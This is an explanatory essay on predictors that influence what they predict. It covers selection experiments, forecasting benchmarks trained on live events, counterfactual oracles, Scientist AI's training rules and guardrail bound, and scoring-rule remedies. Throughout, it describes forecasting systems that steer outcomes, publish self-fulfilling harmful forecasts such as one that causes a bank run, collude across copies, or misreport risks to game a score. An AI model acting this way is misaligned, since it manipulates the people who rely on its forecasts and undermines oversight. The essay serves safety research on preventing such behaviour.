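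The newspaper's retraining also makes the world more predictable, although nothing in it rewards predictability. Whether a run will happen is about twice as uncertain when the newspaper announces 60% as when it announces 10% or 90%, and these readers' reactions push retrained predictions away from 60% in both directions. An assistant that predicts what its user will order for lunch could have a similar effect. If the user tends to order whatever it suggests, the orders become more regular, the retrained assistant becomes more confident, and the user has even less reason to think about what to order. An observer would find this hard to distinguish from steering. Retraining and steering give different results when a self-consistent prediction isn't the best-scoring one, as with the coin, which retraining leaves at 75%.

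### Selection among whole models

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the one that performs best. If they measure performance in deployment, a version's effects on the world count toward its score, even when those effects played no part in its training.

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested whether selection can bring out an incentive that ordinary training hides. They used the problem described earlier, in which a false prediction above 0.5 for one random number stops another from varying at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that predicts accurately has an average squared error of 2 at each step, while one that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the first number has an error of about 1.25. Even so, ordinary gradient training almost never led to the false prediction.

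Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. They judged each learner by its error on the last step of the interval. The loss hadn't changed, but large populations now often learned the false prediction. This was more common with larger populations and more frequent selection. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that happens to predict above 0.5, and because that learner scores well, it gets copied.

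A second test involved no forecasting. An agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by 0.5 and raised its reward at the next step by 1. Cooperation in this test represents any sacrifice made now to change later conditions, and is not necessarily good behavior. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should have ignored the next step and defected every time. Agents almost always defected with ordinary policy-gradient training, while those trained with population-based training often cooperated.

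Selection can favor behavior whose reward comes more than one training step later, which explains part of this result. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with another outer method that maximized reward over an interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced some cooperation even with one-step intervals. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so selection favors it for the benefit it is already receiving.

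The same confusion can arise without any selection. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, again with a discount factor of zero, and in three of five runs the agents kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. These agents mostly repeated their previous choice, so they usually saw defection follow defection, which earned −0.5, and cooperation follow cooperation, which earned 0. Cooperation could look as good as defection, although switching to defection always gained 0.5 at that step. Giving a predictor a short horizon therefore may not prevent steering, because the learning method can credit a policy for conditions that the policy created earlier.

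### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site, where a recommender predicts which kind of article each visitor will click and shows that kind at the top. Seeing an article makes that type of visitor more interested in the topic. Visitors who dislike the top article become less likely to return. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning people's interests, by changing them, or by driving away the people who are hard to predict.

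In 20 trials, recommenders trained with population-based selection became accurate faster than ordinary ones. Visitors' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of visitors changed faster. The site typically ended up with a single type of visitor after a few hundred steps.

The simulation was built so that any recommender would cause some change, and a more accurate one might cause more just by showing people what they already like. The researchers therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. The recommenders trained with selection caused more change than the ordinary ones above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy. The extra influence seems to require a learner that is already fairly good.

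The proposed remedy, context swapping, uses many copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner sacrifices accuracy to make its environment calmer, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, which may be a competitor. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level seen without selection, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work on the simulated news site.

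Context swapping also needs copies of the environment that don't affect one another. A developer can copy a game, but a system that forecasts next month's inflation has only one economy to work with.

These experiments don't show how often selection would teach a large model to steer. Some of the learners had a single adjustable number. In their theoretical work, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a search over training settings can also favor learners that shape outcomes, if it selects learners by their accumulated score. An everyday example is an A/B test in which a company gives two versions of a forecaster to separate groups of customers and keeps the one with the better record.

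### Forecasters in training now

Reinforcement learning on live outcomes rewards steering most directly, because it strengthens whatever the model did before a good score. How much this matters for a forecaster depends on what it can do before the event and whether anyone sees its forecast.

*FutureWorld* (2026) trains language models on events that haven't happened yet. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had already resolved. *FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that replays the news from January to March 2026 day by day, and it doesn't train the models.

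| System | What the model can do | Can its output reach the event? | Wait for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureWorld | Search the web and give a probability | Possible in principle, but the system only stores the forecast | About one day |
| Do Your Own Research | Search, read pages and data from before a cutoff, and give a probability | No, the event is over | None, since the answer is on record |
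| FutureSim | Search archived news, run programs in a sandbox, and revise its forecasts | No, the event is over | Until the simulated date |

FutureWorld comes closest to the setup that could teach steering. At 20:00 each day, it collects about 500 questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model must search the web at least once before it answers. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the results and trains the model on them. On average, it discarded about 36% of questions because it couldn't find an answer. Forecasts improved over eight days of training.

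Since the model could only search and forecast, it had almost no way to improve its score except by forecasting better. The paper reports neither steering nor a test for it. Its results are good evidence that live outcomes can train a forecaster, but we can infer very little from them about what the same training would do to a model with more influence.

The training method also happens to provide some protection. It compares four attempts at the same question with one another, much as the dark-room experiment with household tasks compared several attempts. All four are scored against the same outcome, so if one forecast somehow made the event easier to predict, all four scores would tend to rise together, and the comparison would largely cancel the benefit. Context swapping works in a similar way, by preventing a learner from being the only one to benefit from its influence.

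But sharing an outcome wouldn't be enough for an agent with more powerful tools. Suppose the agent closed the market from the earlier example in one of the four attempts. It would know about the closure only in that attempt, so it would forecast a 5% chance of high sales there. In the other three, it would expect an open market and still forecast 50%. Its expected squared error would be about 0.05 in the attempt that closed the market and 0.25 in the others, so training would reinforce closing the market.

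Afifi and colleagues show that training can change an agent's actions as well as its final answer. Their model could choose what to search for, which pages to read and which financial data to request, but it could only see information from before a cutoff 7 to 90 days ahead of the result. During training, the number of searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25, and the mismatch between the model's stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell by 31%. The reward was one minus the squared error of the forecast, so it credited searches for the accuracy that followed. Surprise-minimizing agents get credit for their actions in the same way. This is harmless here because the tools can only retrieve information and the answers are already fixed. If the model were trained on questions whose outcomes were still open, with an account that could post messages or place trades, the same reward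 would also credit posts and trades that made a forecast come true.

Under both scoring systems, a well-calibrated forecaster can't raise its average by skipping hard questions. Afifi and colleagues give 0.55 for failing to answer, but a forecast of 50% always scores 0.75, so a model can always do better than skipping. In FutureSim, a skipped question scores 0, while an honest forecast that gives one answer a probability of p has an expected score of p², which is never negative. An overconfident model can gain by skipping in FutureSim, because confident mistakes score below zero. If skipped questions were left out of the average, both systems would reward models for choosing easy ones.

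FutureSim can't detect steering because its agents can't change the recorded news. Goel and colleagues chose forecasting partly for this reason, since it saves them from simulating what would have happened otherwise. They say this limits the benchmark's use where predictions affect outcomes. A model that would steer on live questions could get the same score as one that wouldn't.

One of their experiments does show forecasts influencing other forecasts. When three copies of a model could see the group's combined prediction, their forecasts moved closer together, although the researchers had told them the scoring rewarded useful differences from the crowd. The forecasts of copies working alone drifted apart. Live forecasters could affect one another in the same way. FutureWorld's models can read prediction-market sites, and Goel and colleagues mention other benchmarks in which AI agents trade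 on such markets. A trade moves a public price, which people and other forecasters may then use.

### Could a predictor steer without being rewarded for it?

A developer could avoid live rewards by training only on past events. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes four ways a predictor might come to steer even if nobody intended to train it through its effects on the world.

A model could search over possible reports because a developer built it to or because it learned to. For example, a forecasting service might have its model draft ten forecasts and publish the one with the highest expected score. This is harmless if the service estimates the scores without considering readers' reactions. But if the estimates include those reactions, the service would publish 97% for the bank run, even though the model that writes the drafts could be perfectly honest.

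Selection pressure can come from a developer, but also from economic competition if customers move to the forecaster with the best record. The pressure is weaker when rivals forecast the same event, since a forecaster that makes the event more predictable helps the others too. It is stronger when each forecaster has its own clients, as with software that predicts which of a company's employees will quit.

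Developers might also build powerful models without using gradients. Agents that learn by keeping notes already do a mild form of this. In FutureSim, agents wrote down lessons from resolved questions and consulted them later, and the three models tested without this memory did worse. Those lessons can't include the effects of the agents' own forecasts, because the news was recorded beforehand. An agent with a real audience could note that its boldest public forecasts tend to come true, and make more of them, without any change to its parameters.

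The remaining route is generalization, or how a model behaves in situations its training didn't cover. A model trained only on history may later have evidence that people will read its answers and react to them.

People disagree about how serious this problem is. Careful credit assignment seems to solve it. Developers reward self-fulfilling predictions when they read a prediction, act on it, and then train on whether it came true, but they avoid this if nobody sees the prediction until the event is over. Others reply that a capable model can infer that self-fulfilling answers exist without ever having produced one in training. Its training data describes bank runs and stock-market panics, and it can apply the same reasoning to its own readers.

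A model could know that such answers exist without choosing them, so the reply also needs to explain why it would pursue a better score. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, explains how that could happen. On historical data, a policy of reporting the probability the model believes gives the same answers as a policy of reporting whatever will score best, because a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best report when the report can't affect the event. Training therefore doesn't select between them. Suppose that, after deployment, an announcement of either 80% or 30% would turn out to be exactly right. The honest policy allows either report, but the score-maximizing policy picks 80% because its expected log score is −0.50, compared with −0.61 for 30%.

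Hudson and Treutlein also give a reason to expect training to produce the honest policy. Both policies have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximizing one must also calculate what to report. During training, that extra calculation never changes the answer, so a learning process that favors simpler solutions should leave it out.

This argument is good when applied to a model that learns only to forecast from old data. It is less convincing for a general-purpose language model also trained with reinforcement learning on many other tasks. If those tasks rewarded working out how to get a high score, the model may already be able to do the extra calculation, and using it for forecasts would add little complexity. So far the dispute is about which policy training is more likely to produce, and the forecasting experiments above don't settle it.

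Training on historical data also leaves open what kind of accuracy the model aims for. It could aim to be accurate when it makes a forecast, or to have its forecast match the eventual result. These aims are equivalent if the model can't act before the result is in. But if a company later gives the model tools, the second aim would give it a reason to help its old forecasts come true. A model could also try to maximize its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer, which would be a reason to seek many easy questions, or to minimize its total error, which would be a reason to avoid being asked anything. Hudson and Treutlein think it plausible that training produces a model that considers each question separately, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

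Even an honest model might not be safe, because honesty alone doesn't determine which self-consistent prediction about the bank it would announce. Hudson and Treutlein would prefer an oracle that ignores the consequences of its answers. They think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default if it must also ignore indirect connections, such as what its answer implies about the answers of similar models.

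Developers could test for the score-maximizing policy by describing the election example to a trained forecaster, including how donors respond to its announcements, and asking what probability it would publish. An answer near 77%, the best-scoring one, would suggest that the model had learned to steer even though its training never rewarded steering. The self-consistent answer, 70%, would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have detected that the question was a test.

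## Can training cut a predictor off from the effects of its answers?

A forecaster trained only on past events gets no reward for influencing them, but it also gets no practice on questions that are still open. Developers can score it on live events without rewarding influence if they score only forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system trained this way a counterfactual oracle. A more recent proposal, Scientist AI, uses no results from deployment.

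### Scoring only the hidden answers

Someone asks the oracle a question, and it writes an answer. Before anyone sees the answer, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an "erasure", which means that nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is therefore

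reward = I × score of the answer

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle has to write its answer before the draw. The answer affects the reward only if an erasure follows, and in that case it can't affect the outcome. A proper scoring rule favors honesty under that condition, so the best answer is the probability of the event in a world where nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the newspaper's oracle is forecasting a bank run that has a 30% chance of happening if the newspaper prints nothing, and that erasures happen 1% of the time.

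| Answer | Log score if hidden | Reward if read | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.765 | 0 | −0.0076 |
| 30% | −0.611 | 0 | −0.0061 |
| 97% | −2.464 | 0 | −0.0246 |

An oracle scored on every forecast did best by announcing 97% and causing a run, whereas the counterfactual oracle does best by answering 30%. The erasure rate multiplies every expected reward by the same amount, so it determines how fast the oracle learns but not which answer is best. At a rate of 1%, the newspaper has to ask about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers.

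The oracle also must not be able to influence the draw. Log scores are negative, so an oracle that could influence the draw would have an incentive to prevent erasures. If the scores were positive, it would have an incentive to cause erasures.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. With no published prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8. The self-consistent prediction for that company, the one that would come true when published, is 10.5. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero during training. Its error on published predictions did not, because it had learned to predict what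 would happen if no prediction were published.

The method works only for questions whose outcomes someone measures after an erasure. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the hospital has to try the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Otherwise there will be no outcome to score the prediction against.

It can also fail when people have another oracle to consult. Suppose two newspapers use copies of the same oracle with separate draws, and either newspaper alone can move readers as much as before. When an erasure hides one copy's answer, people almost always still read the other's. If both copies answer 97%, the hidden one has an expected log score of about −0.27, because the published one has made a run likely. If both answer 10%, the score is about −0.33. Copies that can work out that their answers will match therefore once again have a reason to cause the run. Armstrong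 and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. In a comment on a post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, raymond d objects more broadly that counterfactual questions stop working if AI systems collude.

### Erasing the answer only in a model

Hiding real answers deprives the people who asked for them. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a variant that never hides an answer. The oracle learns a model of how the world responds to what appears on its screen. It then plans in a version of that model in which people always see a blank screen, picks the answer that best predicts what happens there, and shows that answer to real people.

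In the causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use, a counterfactual oracle's score depends on a second copy of the world, and no arrow leads from its answer to that copy. The oracle therefore has no incentive to influence the actual world.

Holtman's variant makes the model harder to learn because the real screen is never blank, so the oracle has no record of what people do when they see a blank one. Real erasures would supply that record. Holtman suggests using occasions when the answer people received was to another question and told them nothing about the current one. That could work for a newspaper that asks about a different bank each day, but less well if readers expected a daily forecast for the same bank, because they might take a missing forecast as bad news.

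### A forecast for a world without the forecast

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that counterfactual answers describe the wrong world, since they assume that nobody will read them and any reader knows this is false. In one of Heitzig's examples, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. With no forecast the chance is 40%, so a counterfactual oracle announces 40%. The announcement lowers the chance to about 31%.

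The objection doesn't matter for questions such as whether it will rain, because the answer has no effect on the outcome. It also matters little for some rankings. If someone asks which of the 26 companies will earn the most, naming the top company raises its profit, so it stays on top. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions "top answer preserving".

For warnings, the counterfactual answer is often the useful one. In the epidemic example, where no announcement is self-consistent, a counterfactual oracle can correctly report that the wave of cases is certain if nobody reads its forecast. The policymakers then impose social distancing, which prevents the wave. Holtman likewise wants forecasts of risks to prevent what they predict.

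Heitzig's objection is strongest when readers need to know what will happen now that the forecast is public. For example, the founder may be deciding whether to quit her job, or a bank's customers whether to withdraw their savings. If publishing a 40% forecast makes the actual chance 31%, the forecast misleads the founder, even though the oracle had no incentive to mislead anyone. To address this, Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

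The objection also applies to an early version of Scientist AI. In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed that the system make its predictions for a simulated world where it didn't exist or had no effect. The 2026 version instead has the predictor account for the effects of its answers.

### Training on a fixed record

Scientist AI is a project of the research organization LawZero. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup accurately. The player could predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. The proposed solution is consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the model's own deployed outputs.

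Bengio and colleagues define an ideal for the predictor to approach, called the posterior. It averages the predictions of a broad range of possible explanations of the world, giving each a starting weight and adjusting that weight by how well the explanation accounts for a dataset. The posterior depends only on the starting weights and the data, so every question has one right answer. Three rules are meant to keep training aimed at that answer.

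The dataset stays fixed for the whole training run, so if the predictor's answers change the world during training, those changes don't enter the data.

Developers also can't use the results of deployment to reward, rank or select predictors. That includes choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Keeping the checkpoint with the best record in deployment would be the kind of selection that favored announcing 83% for the coin whose bias depended on the forecast.

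Finally, the predictor has to treat its own answer as an intervention, something set from outside, rather than as evidence. For example, if an analyst warns that a bank may fail, the warning is evidence that the bank's books look bad. If someone forces the analyst to issue the warning, it is not evidence about the books, though it may still frighten customers. Under this rule, a hypothetical answer can change the predictor's view of the future but not of the past.

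Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, express this as a question about what would happen "if you were to output q". In the bank example, the predictor would estimate the chance of a run if it announced 10%, if it announced 30%, and so on. It can learn about such effects from records of other people's forecasts, and Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small staged situations in which a prediction affects its outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering these hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem. Holtman's oracle has a similar difficulty with the blank screen, since most possible announcements have never been made.

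### A symmetry test for hidden preferences

Bengio and colleagues also state consequence invariance mathematically. Roughly, if someone swaps future outcomes that were equally likely to begin with, training should treat the swapped predictor the same as the original.

Their example is a point that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could move the point to +5 and hold it near there while staying perfectly calibrated. Requiring symmetry prevents this, though requiring accuracy doesn't. A predictor that passes the test must treat left and right as mirror images, so if it pushes right at −3, it must push left equally hard at +3, which means it can't push the point toward +5 from both positions.

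A predictor that passes the mirror test can still push the point toward zero, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because zero is its own mirror image. The test also permits something closer to surprise minimization. A predictor could give the point a 75% chance of moving outward everywhere except at zero. This would make the steps easier to predict, lowering the predictor's average surprise from 0.69 to 0.56 per step.

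A reward for live accuracy would also pass this mirror test, since the mirror image of a predictable world is equally predictable. The symmetry can exclude a preference for one outcome over its mirror image, but the rule against using deployment results is needed to exclude a preference for predictability. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the two requirements to future work.

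### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training could also produce a predictor that causes harm by accident, without any reward for doing so. Bengio and colleagues bound the chance of this for a predictor whose answers pass through a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail's outside code queries the predictor for how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the code withholds the answer.

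The guardrail is only as good as the predictor's estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, as judged by the ideal posterior. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. Going from 1% to 2% raises them by about 0.70.)

Now imagine all the predictors that random initialization could produce, sorted into narrow bands by their training loss. At every step of training,

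chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The bound holds because the dangerous share within each band is at most R before training, and training multiplies it by at most C. The overall chance is an average of the shares after training, so it can't exceed C × R either. The bound is useful only if C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be directly computed in practice.

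They expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But a neural network's errors are unlikely to be close to independent, because the same parameters produce all of its answers. One general mistake, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a million made that mistake, R would be at least one in a million, far higher than 10^−20,000.

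The argument for a small C relies on consequence invariance. Since no training signal favors dangerous predictors for the harm they would cause, training can make them more common only through an accidental connection with something it does favor. It is easy to imagine such a connection. If treating flattery as harmless made the rest of the data simpler to fit, most trained predictors might treat it as harmless even though few random ones did. C could then be too large for the bound to be useful.

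Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with the same loss to see whether anything visible to the training algorithm, such as the size of its updates, helps identify the dangerous ones. They also suggest searching a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would disprove a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

A further assumption is that the guardrail would keep even the ideal posterior's answers within the limit. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but the limit applies to all of them together. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.05, and the increases added up, a 1% risk would become 60%. Because the posterior also determines what counts as dangerous, the bound doesn't cover hazards that the data give no reason to expect.

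A simpler result holds for unlimited computing power. The predictor then approaches the posterior, so the argument doesn't depend on C or R, although it still assumes that the guardrail is adequate. That assumption and the accuracy of training are easier to understand than C and R, but the result doesn't establish how much computing power is enough.

### Who picks the self-consistent answer?

A predictor that accounts for its own influence may find several self-consistent answers, such as 10%, 60% and 90% for the bank, but the newspaper can print only one. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the outside code, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

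One criterion they allow is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted harm. The code would then print 10%, and the bank would probably survive. The developers are still choosing an outcome, but they do so openly, and others can inspect the rule. The rule is harder to apply to an election in which predicting either candidate's victory could make it happen, because people disagree about which result would be harmful.

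Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the most uncertain answer, the newspaper would print 60%, and a run would become more likely than not. For this bank, the neutral rule is much more dangerous than the one that favors an outcome. Heitzig worries about giving the system any discretion over which answer to pick, since a capable system could use it to favor some outcomes. A fixed rule removes that discretion, but someone still has to choose the rule.

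### The data and the next training run

The dataset needs careful labeling before training begins, because most text is what people chose to write, and a model that learns to imitate it may also learn to imitate their goals. Bengio and colleagues would therefore record a thermometer reading as a fact, but an article about global warming as a claim by a named source at a certain time. The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true. If the internet filled up with pages saying that the earth is flat, the predictor would learn more about the people who wrote them but little about the earth.

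So far this step is only a list of requirements, without an algorithm that meets them. Software would have to label any dataset large enough to be useful, and the predictor would be trained to treat any false claim labeled as a fact as true. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and propose handling them with data checks and more cautious answers. They also don't want to initialize the predictor from an existing language model. Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Bengio, notes that full-scale training from scratch would be expensive.

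Even if the dataset is fixed during each training run, the next run may use a larger one that includes what happened after the previous predictor gave its answers. Each run can follow the rules while the sequence of runs forms a feedback loop, much as ordinary retraining does. This loop doesn't necessarily train predictors to steer outcomes, but it can determine which self-consistent answer the forecasts settle on.

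Scientist AI has an advantage over ordinary retraining here, provided the new records include the old predictor's announcements. The next predictor can then try to learn how much each announcement affected the outcome. This won't help where decisions based on earlier predictions have removed the evidence. For example, if a hospital denied treatment to patients with a poor prognosis, its records won't show whether treatment would have saved them.

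The rule against selecting predictors by their deployed results also has to apply between training runs. That is harder to enforce, because the people who decide which version to develop further will know which one customers preferred. If a company funds the successor of whichever forecaster had the best record last year, it is selecting on the consequences of the forecasts, even if those consequences play no part in any training run.

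### Agents built on the predictor

The bound covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude the safety of agents built on top of it. A simple program could create such an agent by querying the predictor about the consequences of each possible action, then taking the action with the highest predicted profit. The system would pursue profit even if every prediction were honest. If the program instead took whichever action made future forecasts most accurate, it would close the market, as the surprise minimizer did.

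*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledged in 2025 that someone could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and repeatedly feeding back the results. Bengio and colleagues would keep any agency in the outside code and have the predictor check that code's actions for harm. They warn that training the predictor on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure their design is meant to remove. Avoiding such training matters for their own plans, since Wiblin lists using Scientist AI as a guardrail as the near-term goal and using it as an agent as a longer-term one.

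Raymond d argues that the 2025 paper distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. The paper treated a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and a classifier trained on the log score as not goal-directed. But someone could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. If someone then plays its top-rated move each turn, the classifier is playing chess, although nothing inside it has changed.

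One commenter in the same discussion, who didn't claim to speak for Bengio, accepts that agency comes in degrees and argues that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when rewards depend on outcomes, when those outcomes are further in the future, and when the system and the world interact more often. An AI trained for years on a company's stock price would be at the higher-risk end of this range, and a model scored directly on its answers would be at the lower-risk end. Fornasiere and colleagues' 2026 overview also treats agency as a matter of degree, dividing it into intelligence, goal-directedness and the range of available actions. They want Scientist AI to have a lot of intelligence but little of the other two.

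That answers the complaint about a sharp line, but the chess example still shows that a predictor can become part of an agent without further training. The training rules can affect whether the predictor would distort its answers. A classifier rewarded for its accuracy on the games it steered would have an incentive to rate a bad move highly if that led to positions that are easier to judge. A classifier that learned from a fixed set of rated moves had no such incentive, because it got no credit for the games that followed.

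Raymond d also points out that several models of the world might fit the data equally well but disagree about everything else. A very capable system could choose among them, and people might not be able to detect the choice. The ideal posterior leaves no such freedom, because it averages over all the models. If two equally good theories put the chance of an event at 20% and 80%, the right answer is 50%. But a real predictor only approximates that average, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it might have internal beliefs it can't or doesn't express in its stated explanations. Their argument that such a predictor is unlikely to use this freedom for serious harm again depends on C and R.

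## Can a predictor whose answers matter be given no reason to favor an outcome?

Counterfactual oracles and consequence-invariant training give a predictor no credit for its effects on the world. Neither covers a forecaster whose developers publish its answers and then score them against what happens. Some designs allow people to react to the answers, but change how the answers are scored or what form they take.

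### A score that makes misreporting expensive

In the election example, an oracle that maximized its log score overstated the candidate's chance by 5 points. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies whether fines could prevent this. By Chan's formula, an oracle with a quadratic score would announce 80% in that election, where the self-consistent answer is 70%. If an auditor also fined it for departing from 70%, and the expected fine were twice the score's own penalty for an error of that size, the oracle would announce 72%. Larger fines would bring the answer closer to 70%, but no finite fine would make it exactly 70%.

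Chan suggests fixing the pay so that it doesn't depend on the outcome, while still imposing the fine. Even a small expected fine then makes 70% the best answer. This might work for a human expert on a salary, but Chan doesn't know how to impose such a fine on an algorithm. The auditor would also need a good idea of the true probability, in which case the oracle would be of little use.

Oesterheld and colleagues look for a score that needs no auditor. Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no question comes from a curve G that bends upward, where G(p) is the expected score for correctly forecasting p. If the oracle announces p and the actual chance is q, then

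expected score = G(p) + G′(p) × (q − p)

Here G′ is the slope of the curve. If the announcement moves the chance to f(p), the best report satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The left side is the oracle's error. On the right, f′(p) is the oracle's influence, which the designer can't change. G′ measures how much the oracle gains when the event becomes more likely, and G″ measures how heavily the score penalizes a small misreport. The designer wants G″ to be much larger than G′ everywhere. The exponential curve G(p) = e^(Kp)/K achieves this when K is large, because G′/G″ is always 1/K.

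In the election, where the oracle's influence is 0.25, K = 25 gives an error of 0.25/25, or 1 percentage point, so the oracle announces 71.3% when the actual chance is 70.3%. The designer can make the error as small as they want by increasing K, provided they know an upper limit on the oracle's influence.

Under this score, some errors matter far more than others. With K = 25, the same misreport lowers the expected score e^20, or about 485 million, times as much near 90% as near 10%. Halving the error bound to half a percentage point squares that ratio. A model trained on this score could learn to forecast likely events well and unlikely ones hardly at all. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees small errors must have stakes that vary exponentially, so choosing a different curve would not avoid the problem.

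The exponential score also gives the oracle a preference about outcomes. An honest forecast of 90% scores far higher than an honest 10%, so when several answers are self-consistent, the oracle favors the highest. With K = 25, the newspaper's oracle would announce a 94% chance of a bank run, and the actual chance would be about 92%. If the designer reversed the curve to reward low forecasts, the oracle would announce 8% and the bank would probably survive. Both forecasts are fairly accurate, so how likely a run is depends on the direction of the curve, which has nothing to do with accuracy.

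### Why a third outcome breaks the method

Now suppose three candidates are running. A has a 60% chance of winning, and B and C have 20% each. For every point the oracle moves from C to B in its forecast, A's chance rises by a quarter of a point and B's and C's fall equally, perhaps because their supporters quarrel over the forecast. An oracle rewarded with a log score would then overstate B's chance and understate C's by 2.7 points each, announcing about 22% for B and 17% for C when each has just under 20%. The gain from making A's victory more likely grows in proportion to the misreport, while the penalty grows with its square, so a small enough misreport always raises the oracle's expected score.

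A designer could raise the penalty for confusing B with C in this race, but no scoring rule can do so for every possible forecast. Forecasts with three outcomes form a triangle, and the expected score for honesty is the height of a bowl over that triangle. A contour line joins forecasts at the same height. If the oracle shifts its report along a contour and readers react in a way that moves the true probabilities uphill, the gain is proportional to the bowl's steepness. The penalty is proportional to the steepness times how sharply the contour bends. Steepness cancels out when the two are compared, so making the bowl steeper doesn't remove the problem.

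Only the bend in the contour can help, and any contour around the middle of the triangle has to bend gently somewhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove that for every proper rule, readers can react in a way that produces an error above a fixed minimum. When influence is small, that minimum shrinks only in proportion to it. Yes-or-no forecasts lie on a line, which has no sideways direction, so the exponential curve works for them.

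### Paying two predictors for the difference

*Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without extra care and 20% with it. As in the epidemic example, an oracle that maximizes its score announces exactly the threshold, 70%, so the hospital withholds the extra care and 90% of these patients die.

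The hospital could ask for the risk under each option instead. But it would test only the forecast for the option it picked, as with the shop choosing between two advertising campaigns. An oracle could correctly forecast that 90% die without extra care and falsely forecast that 95% die with it. The hospital would then withhold the care, and the oracle's expected log score would be −0.325, higher than the −0.500 for honest forecasts.

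The proposed solution is to ask two predictors both questions and pay each one the difference between their scores on the option that the hospital chooses:

payment to A = A's score − B's score

Withholding care would raise each honest predictor's own score by 0.175, so the difference between their scores would stay the same. Neither predictor gains or loses when the outcome becomes easier or harder to predict. A predictor can gain only by being more accurate than its rival.

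The hospital also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. One that works is to use the more optimistic forecast for each option. The table assumes that both predictors correctly give 90% for patients without extra care.

| Forecast risk of death with extra care | Does the hospital give it? | Payment to A | Payment to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 20% | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| A says 95%, B says 20% | Yes | −1.91 | 1.91 |
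| Both say 95% | No | 0 | 0 |

If both predictors lie, neither is ahead, but either could gain 1.91 by telling the truth, because the hospital would follow the lower figure. Understating the risk also fails. If A claimed that only 10% die without extra care, the hospital would withhold that care and A would lose 1.76 to an honest B.

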